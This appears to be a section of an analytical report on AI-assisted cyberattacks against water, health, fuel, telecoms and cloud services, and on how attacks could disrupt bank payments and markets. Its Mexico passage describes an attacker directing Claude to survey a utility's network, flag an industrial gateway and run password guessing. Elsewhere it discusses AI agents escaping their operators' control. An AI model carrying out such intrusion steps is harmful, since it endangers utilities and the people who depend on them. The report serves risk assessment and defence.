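| Food | Medium: connected factories and refrigeration | Medium: many producers, fewer distributors | Low: usually days | Medium: staff can take orders by hand but not cool food |
| Fuel and transport | Medium: weak remote logins | High: single pipelines, shared airport software | Low: days for fuel; flight delays are rarely dangerous | Medium: slow, partial service |
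| Telecoms | Medium: old routers, better-funded owners | High: a few operators per country | High: emergency calls fail at once | High: no substitute |
| Cloud computing | Low: expert staff, constant updates | High: a few providers worldwide | Medium: depends on the customer | High: customers can only wait |

Nobody has measured all six sectors on one scale, so these ratings are judgements based on a small number of cases. Water systems look the easiest to break into, while a successful attack on health care would probably kill people soonest. A failure at a large cloud provider could affect the most people, but these providers are also the hardest of these targets to attack.

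An attack that nobody controls would tend to do damage where weak targets are most common. In February 2026, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described to Axios a scenario in which an attacker outside government loses control of its AI agents and they hit something poorly protected, such as water or the food supply.

### Water

In July 2026, hackers attacked American water utilities through their programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 targeted systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which can lock operators out of their equipment. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states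 has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so 100 is roughly 0.2 percent of them. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports at least 12 affected states and blames hackers linked to Iran, but CISA had not named a culprit when it published its figure.

Nothing suggests that the attackers used AI, and they had little need for it because most of the controllers had default or weak passwords. Many controllers were connected directly to cellular modems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that contractors may have put most of the exposed controllers online without telling the utilities.

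Because 42 percent of the known flaws have no fix, many of these systems would stay vulnerable even if their owners patched promptly. Disconnecting them works whether or not a patch exists, and CISA has urged owners to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible (Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*).

Chris Inglis, the former national cyber director, told CBINEWS that the attacks exposed 40 or 50 years of "technical debt", meaning maintenance that owners had put off. He said people had known about the flaws for years but had not fixed them because they seemed minor and were awkward to exploit. Leaving such flaws unfixed is less defensible now that an agent can work through them for a few dollars than it was when an attacker's time was expensive.

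Water gets a medium rating for suppliers because each utility runs its own plant, so breaking into one does not disable the others. But small utilities often share contractors, and a contractor's remote access may let an attacker into several plants. Water's rating for speed is also medium because most systems keep treated water in tanks, so taps rarely run dry immediately, and a boil-water notice protects people if it comes in time. An attack that disrupted treatment without anyone noticing would be worse, and a loss of pressure would affect hospitals and fire services immediately.

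### Health care

Two attacks in 2024 showed how much hospitals depend on companies that most patients have never heard of.

Change Healthcare, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, processes about 15 billion medical transactions a year, including insurance claims and prescriptions. In February 2024, criminals entered through a remote login that did not require a second proof of identity, then encrypted the company's systems. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not send bills. In an American Hospital Association survey of almost 1,000 hospitals, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and put the attack's total cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.

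Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London, was a much smaller target. A ransomware attack in June 2024 led two hospital trusts to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned operations. Staff could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they relied on type O, which is safe for most people, and the health service had to appeal for donors nationwide. A year later, one of the trusts confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. The trust's investigation listed a long wait for a blood test result among several contributing factors.

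The attack contributed to a death, but the roughly £33 million it cost Synnovis is less than a twentieth of the $1 billion at the bottom of the damage scale.

Deaths like this one are hard to attribute to an attack because the patients were already ill. Comparing many hospitals gives a better estimate. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health researchers McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, used Medicare records to estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare is the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, so its records leave out most younger patients, and the true total is probably higher.

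Hospital equipment is often old, and WannaCry disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts in 2017, largely through unpatched Windows machines. Hospital equipment gets a medium rating because most scanners and monitors are on a hospital's internal network, whereas many water controllers are connected directly to the internet. Staff can use paper records for a while, though this is slower and leads to some errors, but blood tests still need working machines.

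Michael Sulmeyer, a former senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, told Axios that it would be "a very small step" to have an AI model pick out vulnerable hospitals and take them offline. The evidence supports him on the break-in itself, since criminals already get into hospital systems without much AI. The same month he spoke to Axios, a ransomware attack led the University of Mississippi's hospital system to close all its clinics.

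### Food and manufacturing

Food supply is spread over many farms, factories and shops, and most households have a few days' food at home. Distribution is more concentrated. When an attack in June 2025 stopped the ordering systems of United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American chain Whole Foods, shelves emptied in some shops within days. But nobody went hungry, because people could shop elsewhere.

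Refrigeration leaves less time. According to US food-safety guidance, a full, closed freezer keeps food safe for about 48 hours without power, and a refrigerator for about four. The 2026 attack on freezers in European supermarkets therefore deserves attention, even though a single shop's stock is worth little. The same refrigeration controls may run in hundreds of branches, and staff can move or throw away the food but cannot keep it cold manually.

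Factories have the same problem on a larger scale. Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025 and began restarting production only on 8 October, more than five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Thousands of suppliers depended on one customer, the reverse of the dependence in the hospital cases.

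This attack on one company cost about a quarter as much as NotPetya. It harmed jobs and profits rather than anyone's safety, so a car factory ranks below a laboratory on the speed test, even though the attack cost many times more.

### Fuel and transport

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, criminals got into its office network with a leaked password for an old remote-access account that had no second login step. There is no sign that they reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself because its billing systems were not working and it feared that the attack would spread.

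The pipeline was shut down for about six days, although Colonial ran one section manually before the general restart. More than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the FBI recovered roughly half of it.

The Colonial Pipeline attack shows that an attacker can stop industrial equipment without understanding it. An agent that knew nothing about pipelines could have caused the same shutdown by encrypting office computers. But it could not have chosen how long the shutdown lasted, and the attack did not damage the pipeline.

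In transport, staff can often keep a reduced service going. After an attack in September 2025 on check-in software shared by several European airports, including Heathrow and Brussels, staff wrote boarding passes by hand. The halt to US flights on 13 November 2026, which was not caused by an attack, delayed thousands of flights. Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, calls it the longest nationwide ground stop since 11 September 2001. Controllers kept aircraft on the ground because that is the safe response, so a failure that quickly becomes obvious causes long delays but few deaths.

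### Telecoms and cloud computing

The worst known attack on a telephone company hit Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in December 2023. Russian hackers wiped thousands of its servers after months inside the network, and about 24 million subscribers lost service, many for days. Some air-raid warning systems also stopped working. No one can run a mobile network by hand, and people who can't call an ambulance may be harmed within minutes.

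Telephone companies have more money for security than water utilities, but attackers still get in. An FBI official said in February 2026 that intrusions by Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese state, were still "very much ongoing" at American operators, according to Axios. The intrusions were for espionage, which gives the attackers a reason to keep the networks running. Someone who wanted to shut the networks down could do far more harm with the same access. The Swiss attacks involving AI agents also hit telecoms, along with electricity and water, according to the broadcaster SRF, as reported in The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026).

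Cloud companies rent out computing and software from large data centres. Their failures have so far been accidents, so they show how much customers depend on the cloud but reveal little about how easily an attacker could cause an outage. In October 2025, a fault in an automated system that manages network addresses at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted more than a thousand companies for about 15 hours. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: 'Vulnageddon' Arrives, and It's Here to Stay a While* that Microsoft's email service failed for more than 450 million users on 12 November 2026. That is over 50 times the number of computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, though losing email for a few hours does much less damage than losing a computer.

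Equipment has a low rating because these companies can update their own systems quickly, although they have a lot to update. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). To take down a whole provider, an attacker would also have to defeat its separate regions and backups, which no attacker is known to have done.

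### Does AI make industrial expertise common?

These ratings could change if AI gives ordinary attackers the knowledge to manipulate industrial equipment as well as reach it. John Hultquist of Google thinks it will, and several people who test or defend such systems agree. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Samuel Linares of the consulting firm Accenture says that someone who knows nothing about operational technology can now use AI models for guidance in doing "very dangerous things". Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says that attackers used to ignore industrial systems with only a dozen copies worldwide, because whatever they learned about one was useless elsewhere. AI has changed that incentive. Wieczorek now puts the effort at "$3 and three minutes", though he meant this as an illustration, not a measurement.

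The best evidence comes from Mexico. The hackers who used Claude against government agencies there also broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, based on more than 350 files from the operation, describes what happened next:

1. In January 2026, the attacker told Claude to survey the utility's office network. The instruction did not mention industrial equipment.
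2. Claude found a server that connected the office network to industrial systems, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target.
3. It read the manufacturer's documentation and saw that a single password protected the login page.
4. It compiled likely passwords and ran a large automated attempt to guess the right one, which failed.

Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. Claude identified the industrial link within hours of entering the network, a job that usually takes people much longer. The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems.

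So the model supplied limited expertise. Recognising a product and reading its manual is much easier than predicting what will happen in a particular plant when a valve closes. Dragos concluded that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems and mainly make those systems more visible to attackers who are already inside the office network. That conclusion is based on models from early 2026 and could soon be out of date.

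The differences between sites give skeptics a stronger argument. Two water plants with the same controllers may have different pumps, wiring and settings, and no public manual describes the combination. Equipment as rare as Wieczorek's dozen copies is also harder to attack, because a model will have learned little about it in training. But the missing information is often in the operator's own files. Robert M. Lee of Dragos writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that a group called KAMACITE spent months mapping control systems across US infrastructure, and that attackers have been copying configuration files and alarm data. An agent could read such files far faster than a person, but it would still have no safe way to test its plan.

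Physical safeguards are another obstacle. Many hazardous plants have safety systems that shut down a process when pressure or temperature goes too high, whatever the main controls are doing, and some of these are simple mechanical valves that no software can reach. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI predicted in CBINEWS that weaponised AI would disable safety systems and cause physical disasters. In 2017, hackers whom the US government later tied to a Russian research institute got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Although they were well resourced, their software contained a mistake, and the plant shut down safely, which led to their discovery. An AI agent that makes fewer programming mistakes would be less likely to fail this way, but it still couldn't disable the mechanical valves through software.

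Manual control limits damage only if people still know how to use it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Full operation is a demanding standard, since a utility running at half its normal capacity can still keep people alive. The number of sites attacked at once matters more. A contractor who looks after six small utilities can drive to one that is attacked and run its pumps, but if a swarm hits all six on the same night, five have to wait. Manual control is therefore a better defence against the attacks that have happened than against the worst case.

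### Robert Lee's objection to worst-case talk

Lee thinks alarming scenarios distract from defences that are cheap, proven and often missing. His favourite example, retold in SANS Institute's *The Deep Dive*, is a small electricity and water utility in Asia. A leading Chinese state group tried for more than 300 days to reach its operational technology. The hackers got into the office network but no further, because the general manager had put basic controls in place and staff called for help when they detected the intrusion. Lee's advice to the many small American utilities that lack even a firewall was to buy one.

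He also thinks that cybersecurity spending is misdirected. According to a SANS Institute summary of his recommendations, most of it still goes to office systems, although industrial systems run the physical equipment. He cited five controls that the institute chose by studying which defences had worked in past industrial attacks. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* attributes part of the problem to company boards and the regulators who limit what utilities can spend.

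Government officials have made similar arguments. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told a conference in August 2026 that "the immediate challenge is not runaway AI" but resilience, given the old systems still in use. A month later, the FBI's Jason Bilnoski said the defenses that would have stopped yesterday's attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months (Geller (2026), in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*).

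The water attacks strongly support Lee. Better passwords and disconnecting controllers from the internet would have stopped most of them, and would stop an AI agent that tried the same route. His other evidence is weaker. He cites one utility that withstood an attack, but nobody knows how many similar ones failed. He also writes that industrial companies with thorough monitoring contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. But his company, Dragos, sells that monitoring, and companies that pay for it probably do other things well too.

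Lee also does not think the danger is small. He discussed the increasing threat of cyberattacks on physical infrastructure in *OT Under Threat* (2024), an episode of the Cyber Focus podcast, and wrote in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that attackers were already operating inside industrial networks whose owners were not watching for them. He disagrees with how people respond to the danger. He seems right about that in the case of a small water utility, whose only defenses against a swarm of AI agents are measures it should already have taken.

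He is less clearly right about a hospital group or a cloud provider. Good passwords at a hospital would not have restored the blood tests that Synnovis supplied, and to plan for that, a hospital has to imagine losing the whole supplier. CISA's CI Fortify programme, which began in Australia, asks operators to prepare for this kind of failure by working out how they would keep essential services running offline.

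## How an attack could stop payments and bank operations

Banks pay each other through a handful of shared systems, so they have few alternatives if one stops working. Attackers can harm the financial system by stealing money, stopping payments or corrupting the records of who owns what. So far they have mostly stolen money, which of the three does the least damage to people other than the owner.

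### How a payment gets from payer to payee

Suppose a company in Chicago pays $1 million to a supplier that uses a different bank. In the United States, a payment of this size often takes four steps:

1. The company's bank checks the order and subtracts $1 million from the company's account.
2. The bank sends a payment order to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments.
3. Fedwire moves $1 million of reserves, the money that banks keep at the central bank, from the company's bank to the supplier's bank. This step is called settlement. It is final, so the sender cannot cancel it afterwards.
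4. The supplier's bank adds $1 million to the supplier's account.

Payments between countries usually begin with a message over SWIFT, a network that carries orders between banks but moves no money itself.

Settling every payment separately takes a lot of reserves. A clearing house reduces the reserves needed by offsetting payments. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million in return, only $10 million has to move. CHIPS does this for large dollar payments and CLS for currency trades. In securities markets, a clearing house often also guarantees that a trade will go through if the buyer or the seller fails.

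One failure can stop many users at four points:

- A large bank. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018, and the five busiest banks sent close to half of it, according to Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.
- A technology supplier that many banks share. In March 2020, Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its servers to stop an apparent ransomware attack, and some of its customers lost access to payments.
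- A clearing house. If CHIPS or CLS stopped and banks used Fedwire instead, the extra payments would come to about three times the banks' daily reserves.
- The settlement system itself. An operational error stopped Fedwire for several hours in February 2021, and the Federal Reserve extended that day's deadlines so that banks could catch up.

### Theft

In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 false orders over SWIFT to move almost $1 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Five orders worth $101 million went through. About $20 million came back after a bank questioned a misspelled name, but most of the other $81 million disappeared through casinos in the Philippines. The New York Fed held back the remaining orders partly because an address in them happened to resemble a name on a sanctions list.

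The theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 was about 60 times bigger and much faster. About $6.3 billion left the exchange, most of it within 20 minutes, according to AP's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Binance and its partners froze roughly half of the money, and the exchange suspended deposits and withdrawals. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025 (Condon, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026).

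How much AI mattered is disputed. Binance says the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's own AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). These helped them reach the devices of the engineers who ran its wallets, after an intrusion that lasted months (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*). The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. He seems right that the theft is weak evidence of what AI agents can do for an attacker. It better illustrates a risk on the victim's side, since a company that lets an AI tool reach sensitive machines gives the same access to anyone who takes over the tool.

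AI played a clearer part in a series of attacks on Indian banks, lenders and payment companies. CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, first warned about them on 9 October 2026 and named the campaign "Crafty Falcon" in November. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers used publicly available AI hacking tools, which carried out much of each attack with little human help. The attackers often struck at weekends and on holidays, and returned to firms that had not fully fixed the original weaknesses.

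CERT-In found that AI tools had cut the time from break-in to final damage from days to a few hours (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). The stolen money went to "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive such funds, and then quickly moved on through India's fast payment systems (Hindustan Times, *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*, 2026). A bank that waits until Monday morning to check its alerts is too late to stop either the attack or the movement of the money.

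India's cybercrime centre described the unauthorised transactions as "multi-crore". A crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000, so the amounts could have been well below $1 million.

A very large theft does not necessarily stop anyone else's payments. Binance, for example, had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets by 31 October, two days after the theft. A theft endangers other institutions only if they depend on the victim and the victim cannot cover the loss. A thief has to keep some control over the attack, because stolen money is useless until someone moves it to a safe account and launders it, so an attack that nobody directs is more likely to stop a bank from working than to rob it successfully.

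### When a bank cannot send payments

In November 2023, ransomware hit the US brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. The brokerage was a fairly small firm that settled trades in US government bonds for other firms. With its own systems down, it sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The bond market kept working, but the brokerage almost immediately owed a reported $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank through which it settled. This debt was far larger than the brokerage's own capital, and its parent company put in money to cover the gap.

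Eisenbach and his co-authors simulated an attack that stops one of the five most active US banks from sending payments. They took the actual Fedwire payments for each day of 2018, removed those the bank had sent, and left the rest unchanged. The bank could still receive money, because Fedwire credits a bank's account at the Federal Reserve whether or not the bank's own computers work. They call such a bank a "liquidity black hole" because it takes in reserves and pays none out.

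The study counts another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves are more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. On average, an attack impaired 6 percent of banks, but those banks held 38 percent of all bank assets, excluding the victim's. The often-quoted figure that 38 percent of the network would be affected comes from this result. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the average share of assets is 31 percent.

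For example, banks A, B and C might each start the day with $10 million in reserves. A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes A $100 million. None of them can pay in full until money arrives from another, but on a normal day they pass the same $30 million around several times until all the debts are settled.

| Reserves at the end of the day ($ million) | A | B | C | Payments completed |
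|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| A cannot send, and B and C pay what they can | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A cannot send, and B and C wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If B and C keep paying, B sends its $10 million to C and C sends $20 million to A, which then holds all the reserves but cannot use them. Waiting for incoming money first is sensible for each bank because it lets the bank keep its reserves, but if both wait, no payment goes through and everybody who expects to be paid suffers.

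The simulation gave a similar result. When banks held back payments to protect themselves, the share of the network affected rose by only about 1 percent, but the value of missing payments could exceed 2.5 times US daily GDP. That would be only around 5 to 7 percent of the value Fedwire carries on a normal day, which is some 35 to 50 times daily GDP (depending on whether one counts weekends) because most of the value moves between financial firms.

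The example also exaggerates how short of money banks would be, since its banks hold only a tenth of what they have to pay. In 2018, US banks' reserves equaled about two-thirds to four-fifths of a day's Fedwire payments, so most banks could have kept paying for some time. They would be more likely to delay payments out of fear than because they had run out of money.

The study calls a bank "impaired" when its reserves are unusually low by a statistical measure. Such a bank may still have plenty of reserves, and the study does not predict that 38 percent of the banking system would close. Its baseline also assumes that other banks keep paying the attacked bank all day. If they noticed the problem and stopped, they would keep more of their own reserves.

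However, the baseline lasts only one day. If the victim stayed offline, the average shortfall across the system would grow from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. In a follow-up article, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimated that an attack would have had about 50 percent more impact during the market stress of February and March 2020 than in the rest of that year.

A large bank is also a hard target, and a swarm of AI agents that attacks whatever it can break into would get into smaller banks first. Eisenbach and colleagues looked for groups of US banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest banks. They found such a group on 9 percent of days, or 72 percent when they included small US branches of foreign banks. But a swarm would have to hit the right group on the right day, which it would have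 no reason to do unless its operator had studied the payment network.

Attacking a shared supplier is a more plausible way to stop many banks at once, because the attacker doesn't need to know which banks matter. In the study's simulation of an attack on a supplier with several large and medium-sized clients, banks holding an average of 60 percent of all bank assets became impaired.

### When nobody can trust the records

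Corrupted records leave a bank unsure what it owns and owes, which it would still know if it had only lost its computers. If a bank discovers that someone began altering its customers' balances three weeks ago, it has to find a copy from before the changes, then work through three weeks of payments and check them against other banks' records. If it reopens too early, it may pay money to people who don't own it, and settled payments are final. While it stays closed, perhaps for weeks, it takes in other banks' reserves, as the attacked bank does in the New York Fed study.

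If a bank's books were damaged beyond repair, some missed payments might never be made, turning a delay into a permanent loss. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated that if one day's missing payments were never recovered, the worst-hit 5 percent of affected banks would each lose at least 37 percent of their tier-1 capital, the main cushion that protects a bank from insolvency.

Corrupting a bank's records unnoticed is difficult, however. The central bank keeps its own record of each bank's reserves, other banks and clearing houses record what they sent and received, and staff regularly compare these records. An attacker would need to understand the bank's software well enough to make false entries that agree with one another. Wiping the data is much easier, but the bank would notice immediately and could use its backups. Still, an attacker may have plenty of time, since financial firms took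 more than half a year on average to identify a breach, according to 2020 figures cited in the New York Fed study.

In India, attackers have already altered individual records to steal. CERT-In's mid-November advisory described cases, separate from its warning about Crafty Falcon, in which attackers changed business records or the settings for who approves a payment. The victims' own systems then paid out normally, without raising an alarm. The agency blamed gaps in how firms independently verify and reconcile changes. Corrupting a whole ledger would be a far larger attack, but the same checks would have to catch it.

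Recovery would be harder if nobody could control the AI agents that made the changes. An extortionist who is still in control can tell the bank which files were changed, or hand over the keys to encrypted data. Without one, the bank has no one to bargain with. It also has to be sure that no agent remains in its network before it restores the records, or it may have to restore them again.

### What central banks and regulators say

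Concern among officials rose sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the largest Wall Street banks to a meeting about preventing AI-powered attacks on their systems, according to Axios' *AI's threat to your money*. The model also dominated discussions at that month's meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank (Financial Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*).

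These meetings show that officials were worried, but they are not estimates of the risk. In April 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work of a cyberattack, the IMF reported that the largest losses companies suffer from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A loss of that size is serious for one company but small for a national financial system.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* concluded that recent progress in AI had significantly increased the risk to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. It said this was because AI models can find and exploit more vulnerabilities, and because firms that have to patch faster and more often are more likely to break something. The Bank also told firms and authorities to reconsider whether their plans for recovering from a severe attack were still good enough. The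 November edition added that AI agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control.

The Bank planned an exercise for December 2026 in which financial authorities respond to simultaneous incidents involving advanced AI, and its 2027 stress test will include an AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An industry group had already rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider in October. In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 88 percent of responding financial firms expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

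In August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wrote to the G20's finance ministers. In the letter, it asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) calls cyber risk the most immediate concern about advanced AI, after discussing the conflict in the Middle East, government debt and high asset prices. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, describes the letter more broadly, as naming AI-related cyber risk the most immediate concern facing the global financial system.

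Andrew Bailey heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the European Central Bank reached a similar view in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which warns that growing cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers make operational failures more dangerous.

### What existing protections cover

Reserve data vaults are the main protection against losing records. US banks in an industry programme called Sheltered Harbor copy their customers' account data every night to an encrypted store that is separate from their networks and that nobody can alter. If a bank's systems are destroyed, the bank or another institution can use the copy to give customers access to their money.

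The vault has no record of payments made since the last copy, and it cannot process new ones. If an attacker changed a balance before the nightly copy, the vault will contain the false figure. Older copies help only if the bank keeps them and can work out when the changes began.

Delays protect mainly against theft. Most trades in US shares settle one business day later, which leaves some time to find a false order, and banks can hold unusual payments for review. Such checks saved Bangladesh most of its $1 billion. They are weaker where customers expect payments to arrive within seconds, as on the systems Indian thieves used to move stolen money. But a longer delay would leave more trades unsettled whenever a bank stopped working.

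Central bank lending is the best answer to the shortage in the three-bank example. If the central bank lends B and C enough, they can make their payments even though A is holding all the reserves. The 2025 follow-up found that the estimated impact of an attack fell in the second week of March 2020, as the Federal Reserve put large amounts of money into the system. The loans could be enormous, since the $1 trillion shortfall on the fifth day equaled about a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. A central bank can create reserves on that scale, and healthy banks could repay the loans once the missing payments arrived.

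Lending does little to help the bank under attack, because it may have enough money but be unable to send it. If its records are corrupted, it may also be unable to prove that it owns the assets it would use as collateral. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that authorities could publicly certify which banks are unaffected, so that other banks keep paying them, and could build backup facilities for the most important markets.

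The government could also declare a bank holiday, closing banks while staff repair the systems. The United States closed every bank for about a week in March 1933. People used much more cash then, and a similar closure today could also stop card payments and wages unless the authorities exempted them.

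## How false signals and automated trading could cause panic

An attacker can also harm the financial system without breaking into a bank. A false report or a burst of orders can move market prices, and automated trading programs may amplify the move. A rumour can lead depositors to withdraw their money simply because they expect others to do so. Price swings and bank runs like these have both happened without AI agents.

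### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss in well under an hour. The fall started in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by two US regulators, which runs roughly as follows:

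1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Other traders bought futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
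3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' remaining orders came to less than 1 percent of what they had been that morning.
4. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise.
5. Many individual shares kept falling because buyers had withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.
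6. By 3:08 the futures were almost back where they had started. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The program was dangerous because it based its sales on trading volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it tried to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders raised volume to 50,000 by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, it tried to sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared.

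This did not require high-frequency traders to panic. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders kept the same trading pattern while prices fell. All short-term traders combined never held more than about 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was set to sell.

The program's share of the blame is still disputed. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* lists several other suspects, including Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Sarao had placed large sell orders, which he meant to cancel, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much he contributed to the crash. His case is the closest one here to an attack, because he used the orders as false signals.

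### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a trading software error nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had mistakenly installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, unused since 2003, which new customer orders accidentally switched on. The function no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders.

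While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It first estimated its loss at $440 million, or almost $10 million a minute, but the final figure was more than $460 million.

The software had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse.

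Most of the trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six of them, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million five days later.

Knight bore most of the loss, although the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while it accounted for over half the trading in them. An intruder who took over a broker's trading system could plausibly ruin that broker in the same way, but Knight's case gives little reason to think the intruder would also bring down the stock market.

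The Knight case also shows the limits of regulation. Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls to block mistaken orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

### One false tweet

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Share indexes fell about 1 percent within minutes, and Reuters estimated that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value, according to KQED. The AP announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false, and share prices recovered about as fast as they had fallen. Associated Press (2013) also recorded brief moves in oil and government bonds.

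Trading programs are usually blamed for the early selling after the false tweet about Obama. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) describes services that convert news articles into a form that such programs can read and trade on. People could check the story in other ways, and the South China Morning Post's *False tweet that Obama was injured raises social media doubts* describes one trader on the floor of the New York exchange who phoned a client two blocks from the White House. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that programs did much of the early selling, since some people may well have sold before checking.

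The $136.5 billion was a fall in market value that lasted minutes, so it is not comparable to the damage from NotPetya. People who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers, and nearly everyone else ended the day where they would have been without the fall.

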